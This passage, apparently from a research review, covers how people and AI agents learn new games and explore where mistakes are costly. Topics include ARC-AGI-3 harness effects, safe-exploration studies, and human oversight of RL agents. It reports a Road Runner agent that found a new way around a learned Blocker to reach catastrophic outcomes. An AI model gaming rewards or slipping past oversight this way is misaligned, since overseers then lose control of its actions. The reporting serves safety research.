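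In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue that people learn quickly because they use structured knowledge to explain what they see in terms of objects, physical causes and other people's intentions, instead of just finding patterns. They cite the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose experiments suggest that babies expect objects to hold together and move along continuous paths. They also note that DQN, the predecessor of DDQN, had about 924 hours of practice on each Atari game, while the professional tester who set the human score had about two. EMPA strengthens their case, since adding this kind of structure closed most of the gap with people.

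But newer results suggest that designers don't have to build the structure in by hand. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave games of the same type to eight language models that reason in text before they act. They compared how many steps each player took to win a level for the first time. On a scale where zero means the same distribution of step counts as people, the language models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, EMPA scored 0.49 and DDQN scored 3.07. The language models' instructions included a general description of such games and some hints, but no list of possible rules. Whatever they knew about keys, doors and obstacles must have come mainly from training. Lake and colleagues could still be right that the structure is what matters, but a learner can evidently get it from a very large amount of text.

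Other researchers say that evolution and childhood count as training that people have had before they start a game. By the age of 20, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours. On this view, it is unfair to compare that person with an agent that has to learn to see while it learns to play. An untrained agent is more like a newborn, who would also play badly.

In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested how much an artificial learner benefits from earlier experience. Their program, WARC, predicts the next picture in a game and adjusts itself after each move. They followed 69 rules in 20 games, such as "this tile rotates whatever lands on it", and counted how many times each rule had to operate before WARC could reliably predict its effect. WARC learned about 81 percent of the rules when it had first trained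 on recordings of other games, while an identical network that started from scratch learned about 49 percent. Training on more games helped more than training on extra recordings of the same games, which fits the idea that a varied childhood is good preparation for later learning.

WARC's earlier training helped it learn the new rules faster once it saw examples. But it predicted only about 4 percent of the changes correctly the first time a rule operated, and half the rules took about 80 or more examples each to learn.

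Evolution is hard to include exactly in a count of human experience. Our ancestors passed on only their genes, not their memories, so nobody can convert their lives into hours of practice. What to include also depends on the purpose of the count. To compare two learning methods, it makes sense to include everything each learner has experienced. Someone deciding which learner to trust with a bank account cares more about its future mistakes.

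David Silver and Richard Sutton take a third position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human knowledge, because agents can keep gaining experience after they have learned what people know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 human proofs of mathematical theorems and then generated about 100 million more. The game with hidden rewards supports part of their argument, since knowledge that helps an agent learn quickly at first can also stop it from finding something better.

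Results on Atari games provide some evidence that agents can also learn quickly from scratch. In a widely used test, an agent gets 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. A score of 0 percent means it plays no better than at random, and 100 percent means it matches a human tester who had a similar amount of practice. Ye, Liu and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) that their agent, EfficientZero, averaged 194 percent. A few games in which it did extremely well raised this average, and its median across games was 109 percent. A successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), averaged about 243 percent with a median of about 129 percent, among the strongest published results for this amount of play.

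These results show that an agent can start by acting randomly and match a person after two hours. They are much weaker evidence about the first few minutes. When Botos and colleagues ran EfficientZero V2 on their unfamiliar games and included its warm-up training, its distance from people was 3.22, on the same scale that put DDQN at 3.07. Most of the human advantage in new games comes before a from-scratch agent has learned anything useful. This early period is also when a learner with a new allowance is most likely to overspend.

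Silver and Sutton mainly predict how good agents will eventually become, so slow starts don't refute their prediction. Their view and that of Lake and colleagues can both be true if prior knowledge matters most in the first hour and experience matters most after a million hours.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the arrival of language models

Language-model agents have quickly changed this comparison. The clearest record comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games designed to be unlike anything a player has met before. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press keys or click, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

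The score depends on how many actions the player uses:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

If people need 20 actions to finish a level and an agent needs 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25 percent. If it needs 200, it scores 1 percent. An agent can therefore have a fair amount of success and still get a very low total score. Onoda and colleagues connected WARC to a simple program for exploring games, and the combination finished the first level in 46 percent of its runs but scored only 0.46 out of 100.

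When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task and determines what it can remember. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which uses the provider's own methods for managing memory. EconoTimes still reported both Astra scores in late October 2026.

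ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. This mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even without explicit reasoning, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

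An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. It had scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness, which puzzled OpenAI because the model could solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

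The standard harness treats all models alike, so it is better for comparing them with each other. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, and a test that removes most of a model's memory may underestimate what the model can learn. The result with better memory seems at least as relevant for comparing models with people.

Other harnesses have produced equally high scores on the 25 public games. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes one that lets a language model write a small simulator of the game, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels in 6,641 actions, 61 percent fewer than the official human baselines. It scored 100 because finishing in fewer actions than people earns no extra credit.

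Results on the public games call for caution because anyone can study the games in advance. Lehmann and colleagues used feedback from development runs to improve their system before the final test. They also point out that other teams' scores are hard to compare. One team reached 98.98 by having a second model replay the games where the first had done badly and keeping the better result for each, which a person playing a game for the first time can't do.

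A more accurate world model didn't always help. In a comparison using an older model, Lehmann and colleagues automatically repaired the simulator whenever it made a wrong prediction. Its predictions became much more accurate, but the agent scored 83.07, compared with 88.49 when it could choose when to ask for a simulator. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so the gap could be partly luck. When Onoda and colleagues gave their less skilled exploring program a perfect simulator, its score rose only from 0.46 to 1.39. The program still looked for anything new and had no way to tell what would win the game.

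Agents without language have not made similar progress. In tests by Onoda and colleagues, an agent that relearned each level from scratch scored 0.10 out of 100 over its first 1,000 actions, and an agent that acted at random scored 0.05. The best artificial players now use no more actions than people in these games, but they have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They are therefore a far better example of how much prior knowledge helps than of learning from nothing.

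### How people and language models still differ

A model can match people's average time to a first win while failing most of the game, because that average covers only the levels a player won. The games in *Reason to Play* came from a brain-scanning study in which 32 adults had 60 seconds for each level. The adults solved the level in 75 percent of their attempts, compared with 65 percent for the best of the eight language models and 11 percent for the smallest.

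People and the language models differed most clearly after a win. People took a median of 32 steps when they won a level again, far fewer than the first time, because they now knew what to do. The language models took between 45 and 88. Botos and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that some models repeated the winning route exactly, including the mistakes. A model that had gone to a locked door, then to the key, then back to the door would do the same again, even after describing the shorter route in its notes. This tendency was weaker in larger models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it may not last.

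In a second comparison, using brain scans, the language models' internal representations of the game predicted people's brain activity about ten times better than those of DDQN or EfficientZero. The predictions were still weak, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 at best, and the models were given recordings instead of playing. The result suggests that training on text leads a model to represent a scene somewhat as people do, but it doesn't show that the model learns or plans in the same way.

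*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 invented text games with strange hidden rules to try to keep players from relying on what they already know. In one game, a player gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. College students and language-model agents played each game several times, so they could use what they had learned in earlier rounds.

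The best human player in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, ahead of 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the main comparison. An older model, Claude Opus 5, reached 81.8 with a harness from its own developer. The comparison favours people because the human figure uses only the best of the 21 to 30 students who played each game, while each model's figure averages three attempts. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1, so the typical student must have scored lower than the best models. Opus 5.5 also averaged more across all rounds, with 61.0 against 53.5 for the best students.

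The students played differently, though. Li and colleagues measured how similar a player's actions were from one round to the next, and got 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents. After a round that went worse than the one before, these students set a personal best in the next round 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents. These students seemed more willing to abandon a strategy that partly worked. Agents did better in games that needed long, exact sequences of actions or careful calculation, and some students stopped testing ideas in a game that required a lot of patience.

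Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3. They compared 144 successful games from 64 participants with 119 successful games by language models with harnesses. A language model sorted most of the comments into categories, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Both groups relied on what they already knew. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one agent compared a game to peg solitaire. Such comparisons appeared in 26 percent of the human games and 22 percent of the agents' games.

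When people were looking for information, they took 41 percent of their actions just to see what would happen, compared with 11 percent for the agents. Both groups spent about half of their information-seeking actions testing a specific idea. Trying things without a particular idea in mind is inefficient when the likely explanations are already being considered, but it can reveal one that nobody had thought of. It would have helped the players who walked past the hidden rewards on their way to the princess.

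People also left out details of a rule more often, in half of their games compared with 14 percent of the agents' games. For example, they said that an enemy follows the player's path but didn't work out how far behind it stays. One agent, by contrast, recorded the exact positions on an enemy's patrol route and worked out that a round trip took eight moves. People took about 91 actions on average to recognise a rule after it first took effect, and agents took about 24. But the researchers had told people to prioritise explaining themselves over finishing quickly, which probably made them slower. The comparison also includes only successful games, so it can't show whether a vague understanding leads to more failures.

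Precise rules are a disadvantage when they are wrong. In one of the games that Li and colleagues invented, players combine ingredients to make gems. An agent tried one combination, failed, and added a rule to its own instructions against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Like a person who obeys a false warning, it could not discover the mistake while it followed the rule. For Kimi K3, one of the models tested, keeping the full record of earlier rounds worked better overall than three methods that summarised the record as lessons or strategies and a fourth that rewrote the agent's instructions. But for Claude Opus 5, some of those methods worked better than the full record.

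WARC made a related mistake about limits. After learning that a key press moves an object, it often predicted that the object would move through a wall. The first time something blocked a move, its prediction preserved only 58 percent of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89 percent for a copy that had not learned from the game. WARC had learned what the action does before learning when it stops working, much as a learner might find that money buys things before finding that it runs out.

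ARC-AGI-3 includes something like a budget. Of the 69 rules that Onoda and colleagues followed, 21 were counters, such as a bar that gets shorter with every move. A program that looked up what had happened after similar moves could predict many of these counters, because the bar changes the same way each time. But predicting that the bar will shrink is different from planning around it. The study kept only rules that operated at least three times in a typical recording, so it probably provides little evidence about what happens when a bar runs out. It also didn't test whether WARC understood the goal of a game.

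Haunted Inn, another game by Li and colleagues, comes closer to testing that kind of planning. The player assigns guests to rooms, and hidden taboos make some rooms unsafe for some guests. In one run, Claude Opus 5 could state the relevant taboos correctly but still gave each guest the first room that seemed suitable, which left a later guest with no safe room. In the next round, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Many of the preschoolers who had used up their marbles in the first room also changed their plan after one failure.

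## Exploring where mistakes are costly

A player who loses a round of Haunted Inn can start another. Outside games, mistakes use up money or cause injuries, and a learner may not get a second try. People still learn some of their most important skills by trial and error. They can do this because they make many of their mistakes where the consequences are small, and because they tend to explore less when one bad result would do them a lot of harm.

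### Toddlers fall often, but cheaply

In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded children aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The children averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or about one fall every 139 steps. According to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*, the researchers filmed more than 130 infants in a playroom and another 15 at home. The newspaper's figure of 102 falls a day, six times the hourly rate, would add up to about 3,000 falls in a month, so people don't learn everything from a handful of failures.

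These falls do little harm. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Walking and falling*, explain that toddlers are short, light and slow, so a fall involves about 18 times less energy than it would if they had adult bodies and walked at adult speed. Toddlers also grab furniture, bend their knees, put out their hands and mostly land on padded parts of the body. Carers and protected surroundings help too. Only about 3 percent of infants have a fall that needs medical attention.

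Toddlers don't seem to treat a fall as a punishment. They usually go back to playing within two seconds, move around as much as before, and don't avoid the place where they fell. An agent that lost points for each fall would do less of whatever it was doing when it fell. To find out which response is better for learning, Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated robot to walk along routes based on the paths of 75 infants in a playroom. Across 12,500 simulations, the robot earned points for progress towards each destination and lost 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points for falling, depending on the simulation.

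The robot walked farthest and best after training with no penalty, and worst after training with the penalty of 500, even though the test of walking quality took off the standard five points for each fall. A low penalty helped more on routes the robot hadn't practised, perhaps because a high penalty had discouraged movements that would have been useful there.

Even when the penalty was zero, falls took time and so reduced the robot's reward for making progress. The robot could also walk slowly before training began, and learned by adjusting 24 settings of a ready-made walking program. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that an extra penalty is unhelpful when failure already slightly reduces the reward. It wouldn't apply to a robot that broke when it fell.

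Toddlers can learn to avoid a particular danger. After falling repeatedly into a foam pit that looked different from the floor around it, they touched the foam first, hesitated longer, or found another way across. But what they learn about danger doesn't always carry over to a new skill. In experiments that Karen Adolph published in 1997, babies who had learned to slide safely down steep slopes as crawlers lost this caution once they could walk. When an experimenter put them at the top in a crawling position, about half the time they stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and the experimenter had to catch them.

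A small allowance protects a child much as a playroom does. A child who spends all ten dollars on Monday has a dull week, but her parents still make dinner. She can learn from overspending because her parents have limited the harm it can do.

### Adults stay close to what they know

Adults often become cautious when one bad result would end their chance of earning more. In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked 61 adults to look for high rewards among 21 options arranged in a row, where neighbouring options tended to give similar rewards. Each of the nine rounds allowed up to ten choices, but a reward below a set threshold ended the round. Participants knew this rule and saw one safe option at the start of each round, but had to find the others themselves. Between 55 and 80 percent of the options were below the threshold, depending on the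 group.

Someone choosing at random would get through all ten choices about once in 2,900 rounds, even in the group with the most safe options. The participants lasted much longer than they would have by choosing at random, and their scores improved during a round.

Schulz and colleagues compared these choices with the recommendations of a safe-optimisation algorithm. From the results so far, the algorithm estimates the reward of every option and how uncertain each estimate is. It treats an option as safe if

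estimated reward − 3 × uncertainty ≥ limit

Suppose the minimum safe reward is 5, and the algorithm checks each option by subtracting three times its uncertainty from its estimated reward. An option with an estimated reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 passes, because 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. One with an estimated reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 2 fails, because 9 − 6 = 3. Among the safe options, the algorithm favours those that might have the highest reward and those that might show that other options are safe too.

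The participants cared about safety and reward, but not about finding more safe options. The odds that a participant would choose an option were about 2.3 times higher if it passed the safety test, and the effect was about as large if it might have the highest reward. The odds were about a third lower if trying the option could show that more options were safe. The algorithm gradually expands the area it can search safely, while people mostly stayed near options that had already worked.

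In a second experiment, 62 adults searched a grid of 121 squares over ten rounds. In five rounds, a reward below 50 ended the round, and the other five had no limit. In the rounds with a limit, a model that chose squares by how likely their rewards were to be above 50 predicted people's choices best. People were even more cautious than this model and completed more rounds. They seemed to generalise from one square to its neighbours in much the same way with and without a limit, so the limit mainly changed which squares they were willing to try.

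Surprisingly, participants scored higher in the rounds with a limit. Without one, they explored more of the grid and found many poor squares, and each round had too few choices to make up the loss. Caution probably looks better in a short task than it would over a lifetime, when someone who finds a better option early can benefit from it for years.

The experiments used small stakes, with a bonus of at most a dollar. The participants also knew the limit and had a safe place to start, advantages that an agent trained from scratch doesn't have. Their behaviour shows that adults can explore carefully around a stated limit, but not how they would discover an unstated one.

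People can also reduce the risk by testing something before they commit to it. Baker, Pawling and Fairclough (2020), in *Assessment of threat and negativity bias in virtual reality*, had 34 people cross a grid of virtual ice blocks 200 metres above the ground. Some blocks broke, causing a virtual fall. When the risk was highest, participants tested blocks more often before stepping on them and stood more on blocks they knew were safe. Buying the smallest size of an unfamiliar product is a similar test that puts less money at risk.

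The prospect of a loss doesn't always make people cautious. Neuroscience News describes a study in which people explored more when they faced potential losses than when they were seeking rewards. This may be compatible with the results of Schulz and colleagues, because they gave their participants a familiar option that was safe. If every familiar option loses money, it makes sense to try something else.

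### Fear as a brake

The brain may not need to calculate risks as carefully as a safe-optimisation algorithm does. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a place or signal predicts pain, and then responds to it automatically, for example by pulling back. In instrumental learning, it learns which actions lead to good results, as most reinforcement learning agents do. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that learned in both ways.

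The instrumental part of the agent combined rewards and punishments into one score. The fear part recorded only punishments and pushed the agent to withdraw from places where it predicted pain, so even a large reward did not erase its record of the pain.

A number ω, between 0 and 1, set how much fear influenced the agent's choices. In the first simulation, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth one point, and each painful square took away 0.1 points. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 episodes of learning and efficiency by the total steps.

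With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than an agent without fear but took more steps. With ω at 0.9, it did badly on both measures. It avoided painful squares so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal, and because an episode ended only at the goal, it wandered for longer and suffered more pain.

Mahajan and colleagues then let ω change with how surprising recent results had been:

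surprise ← (1 − α) × surprise + α × |latest prediction error|

ω = min(1, κ × surprise)

Here α sets how quickly the average responds to new results, and κ sets how strongly surprise increases the influence of fear. With κ set to 6.5, an average surprise of 0.1 gives ω = 0.65, and an average above about 0.15 gives fear its full weight. As the agent learned what to expect, ω fell, but it settled at 0.42 instead of zero because moves still went wrong 10 percent of the time. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and it needed far fewer steps.

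Fear can also stop an agent from finding a better reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but agents received at least 0.5 in pain on the way to the larger reward. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. As ω increased, agents learned less about the value of the right arm. This caution makes sense only if pain might add up to a fatal injury.

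The fear part learned which squares were painful by visiting them, so it couldn't prevent the first injury. It also relied on prior knowledge, in the form of a withdrawal response that the researchers built in because they assumed evolution had given people one. This response doesn't identify any particular danger, but it helps the learner avoid repeating painful mistakes.

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 28 people, who decided in virtual reality whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back. The wrong choice could be painful. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, half of the trials were painful at first whatever the participant did, but later the right choice avoided pain 80 percent of the time. The researchers expected fear to have less influence once people could control the outcome. They report that the model with adjustable fear captured both the choices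 and the reaction times, although they describe this as a basic test of the idea. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) applies this approach to networks of autonomous agents, where features of radio signals could serve as warning cues.

People sometimes stay afraid of things that are no longer dangerous. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* reports that people kept giving up rewards to avoid a signal they had learned to fear, even though nothing unpleasant happened in any of 324 trials. They avoided it less as the task went on, and less when the reward for approaching it was high. A person who avoids something harmless has few chances to learn that it is harmless, like a player who obeys a false warning about yellow squares.

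Tightwads feel discomfort when they pay. This may restrain their spending much as physical pain restrains other behavior, with the same drawback.

### Children who explore at a cost

Children sometimes keep exploring when adults would stop. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) studied this with a "learning trap", a task in which a learner who tries to avoid losses can form a false belief and never discover the mistake.

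Suppose a player can put blocks on a machine that gives or takes away stickers. The machine takes away two stickers for a large spotted block, so the player decides that all spotted blocks are bad and avoids them. If small spotted blocks win stickers, the player will never find out. Someone who keeps testing spotted blocks will lose more stickers at first but may learn the real rule.

In their first two studies, Liquin and Gopnik found that preschoolers and school-aged children explored more than adults and learned the true rule better. The children may not have realised that exploring was risky, so in a third study the researchers asked participants to predict what exploring would lead to. Children expected losses, as adults did, but still explored more. In the Wall Street Journal article *Why Children Learn Better Than Adults*, Gopnik confirms that the children did incur losses in learning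 more.

A fourth study tested whether children learned more because they were better at interpreting evidence. Children and adults learned about equally well when they saw the same kind of evidence, whether it was the kind adults usually collect or the kind children do. The main difference therefore seems to be what they choose to try, and adults could also learn the rule if they were willing to lose a few more stickers.

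Exploring more isn't always better. Association for Psychological Science's *Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* describes a search game with 25 clicks per round, in which tiles with similar rewards were close together. Children tried more different tiles than adults but scored lower. Adults could use one tile's reward to guess the rewards nearby, whereas in the learning trap a reasonable guess from early results was wrong.

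Children can explore this way partly because adults bear most of the consequences of the children's mistakes. Gopnik writes that young children seem curious "even at risk of life and limb", which is one reason they need an adult nearby. Losing a few stickers to learn a rule is worthwhile for a child, but an adult who tests whether a landlord will enforce the rent deadline may lose more than the lesson is worth.

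### Counting an agent's mistakes during training

Researchers can count an agent's mistakes much more precisely than a child's, because a program adds them up. How safe the agent looks depends on whether they include the mistakes it made during training.

Suppose the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, and two agents both finish training with an average of 20. The first averaged 60 over its first 1,000 episodes and 20 over the next 1,000, for a total cost of 80,000. The second averaged 20 throughout, for a total of 40,000. Their final policies would test as equally safe, but the first agent did twice as much damage while learning.

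OpenAI's Safety Gym, a 2019 collection of simulated robot tasks, measured both. Robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The researchers reported the average cost per step throughout training as well as the cost of the trained policy. Standard agents earned high rewards but also had high costs. Agents trained with the Lagrangian method came much closer to the limit, usually for less reward, but they too learned about the hazards by running into them. *CRAX*, the 2026 collection described earlier, still defines a safe policy by test episodes run after training. Such tests can't show whether an agent that keeps learning after its release will stay safe, because later training could undo what it has learned about a limit.

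The pain totals that Mahajan and colleagues reported in 2025 measure safe learning more directly, because they count every painful square from the first episode onward. Even their best agent landed on painful squares while it learned.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can protect an agent by watching it and blocking dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in three Atari games. Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

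One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on these decisions. The Blocker took over from the researcher, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but did not eliminate them.

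Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped completely. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could score in an episode, so no gain in score could make up for a catastrophe.

Agents in Pong seem to have kept attempting catastrophes mainly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it learns something new. Once an agent rarely entered the forbidden zone, it got few reminders of the penalty. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 percent. When the researchers stopped the network from learning, attempted catastrophes fell from about 12 to 3 per thousand episodes. They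 fell to zero when the agent also always took the action it rated highest. This explains why the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one that had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because an agent could gain by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data probably included too few examples like this for it to detect the danger. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in that data, the death rate of newly trained agents fell to a twentieth of its previous level.

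### How much watching an agent needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to judge each observation. The agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The person would therefore spend about 16,000 seconds, or roughly four and a half hours, judging observations.

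The work was quick only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. After it learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that cautious, collecting 120 examples would have taken around 110 days of nonstop watching. Better agents can therefore increase the human time needed to train the Blocker, because they provide fewer examples of what it has to prevent.

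Dangers that appear late in a task cause a similar problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and it might take 100 million frames to reach them all. A person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer could take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory, as long as the system reliably detects when the agent is about to leave it.

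Carers do much the same with toddlers, watching closely near a road and less closely in a playroom. They also change the environment, for example by putting up a stair gate, so that they have less to watch. Their oversight takes far more than four and a half hours, and children's safe learning looks efficient partly because this time is easy to forget.

A carer who pulls a child back from the road will usually explain why, but the agents got no explanation. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in which an agent that tries to step into lava stays where it is and receives a large penalty. The agent can't tell whether a person stopped it or the environment works that way. Saunders and colleagues suggest that explaining what caused each catastrophe could help a Blocker learn from fewer examples, although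 writing the explanations would take extra time.

An adviser can be useful even with imperfect knowledge. Abel and colleagues prove this for an adviser who can estimate the value of every action to within β. The adviser blocks an action if its estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. If β is one dollar, the adviser might undervalue the best action by a dollar and overvalue another by a dollar. The best action's estimate is therefore at most two dollars below the highest, so the adviser never blocks it. Any action the adviser allows is at most four dollars worse than the best. Small losses can still add up if the agent keeps choosing poor actions that the adviser allows, which is a common way to overspend.

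An overseer can easily block a purchase that would take an account below zero, but stopping a series of smaller purchases from gradually emptying it is harder. Saunders and colleagues tested their method only on catastrophes that the overseer could prevent just before they happened, and they expect it to be less useful when the crucial mistake comes much earlier.

### Practising in a simulator

Mistakes in a simulation do no real harm, so nobody has to watch the agent's every move. Abel and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the agent practises in simulation until a person decides it is ready for the real environment. Researchers could even train the simulated agent to seek out disasters, which would give a Blocker plenty of examples to learn from.

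But practice can only prepare the agent for dangers that the simulator includes. If the simulated bank refuses any purchase the agent can't afford, while the real bank allows the purchase and charges a 35-dollar fee, the agent may learn that trying to overspend is harmless. More practice in the same simulator wouldn't correct this. A toddler's playroom is safer than the outside world, but its floor and gravity are real, so much of what the toddler learns there about balance also applies elsewhere.

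People are particularly hard to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the agent. A seller might raise prices after noticing that an agent always pays, or a fraudster might work out which messages persuade it to send money. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and they argue that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

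They suggest that an agent could instead learn a world model by exploring safe parts of the real environment, then use it to predict dangers elsewhere. Chemists do this when they avoid a substance that has never harmed anyone because they know enough chemistry to predict the danger. An agent that had learned how purchases reduce a balance could likewise predict, while it still had plenty of money, that more purchases would eventually empty its account. It could predict the overdraft fee only if it had met something similar before or read the bank's terms.

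## Giving reinforcement learning agents a limit in words, by example or by feedback

An agent that could read the bank's terms would not have to learn about the overdraft fee by paying it. Researchers have tried giving agents this kind of information as sentences, recordings of an expert, stop signals, safety labels and hand-written rules.

### A budget in plain English

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent reads a limit before it acts. In the simpler version, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid and collects a ball, a box and a key, worth one, two and three points. Some squares contain lava, water or grass. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 area around it.

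Each episode comes with one sentence about a danger. Budgetary sentences limit how many times the agent may enter a type of square. Relational sentences set a minimum distance from it, and sequential sentences forbid something only after another event, such as walking on water after walking on grass. To get natural wording for the budgets, the researchers gave online workers a type of square and a number from zero to five, and asked them to explain the limit to a friend. One worker wrote that lava hurts, and that special shoes let you walk on it "but only up to 5 times, remember!" A student then removed useless answers such as "asdf".

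One of the agent's two parts, the constraint interpreter, is a neural network that turns the sentence into a mask and a threshold. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones that marks the squares the sentence is about, and the threshold is the number of times the agent may enter them. For the sentence about the shoes, a correct interpreter would mark every lava square in view and output a threshold of 5.

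The policy network then chooses a move, using the agent's view, the mask, the threshold and a running count. Each marked square carries the number

entries so far − entries permitted

With a limit of five, the lava squares start at −5 and reach 0 when the agent has used up its allowance, much like the visible balance that Sootla and colleagues gave their agents. A short program adds one whenever the agent steps onto a marked square, so the agent doesn't have to learn to count.

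In the first stage of training, the agent wanders at random for 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, breaking limits freely, while the interpreter learns from the true costs and limits. In the second stage, the policy network trains for about 25 million steps, using penalties based on the interpreter's predictions instead of the true costs. Yang and colleagues found that training the interpreter and the policy network together risked teaching the policy to follow an interpreter that was still wrong.

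### Old limits in new words

The test used 5,000 new maps and 197 new sentences, and changed the key's value from 3 points to −3. The agent could practise the new task, but the environment no longer penalised it for breaking limits. In the grid, the agent earned more reward and broke limits less often than a comparison agent for all three types of sentence. Across all the tests, Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations.

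The comparison agent received the same sentences and trained with the same method for reducing violations. But it had no mask, threshold or running count, so it had to learn to act on the words directly. On the new task it broke limits more often, and in most cases it didn't learn to collect the reward either. The sentences therefore helped little without a built-in way to connect them with what the agent saw and had already done.

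When the sentences were new but the rewards were the same as in training, the agent with the interpreter had the fewest violations for every type of limit, but its lead in reward was clearest for relational and sequential limits. In a harder version with a simulated robot, an agent that ignored the limits earned the most reward when the budget was zero, but it committed many violations.

The test sentences were new wordings of limits the agent had already seen in training. The grid allows only 18 budgets, because there are three types of square and six possible numbers. The results show that the agent could handle new wordings, but not what it would do with a new number, as in "up to seven times", which any English speaker would understand immediately.

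In the grid, the agent needed 787 training sentences, 10,000 maps and about a million random steps with true costs before it began learning to act. It learned all the English it knew from those sentences. A person who already knew English would very probably need one sentence, although the researchers didn't test people.

### Starting with a model that can read

A language model pre-trained on large amounts of text can supply much of this knowledge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used two such models to predict costs, so the agent never received the true cost.

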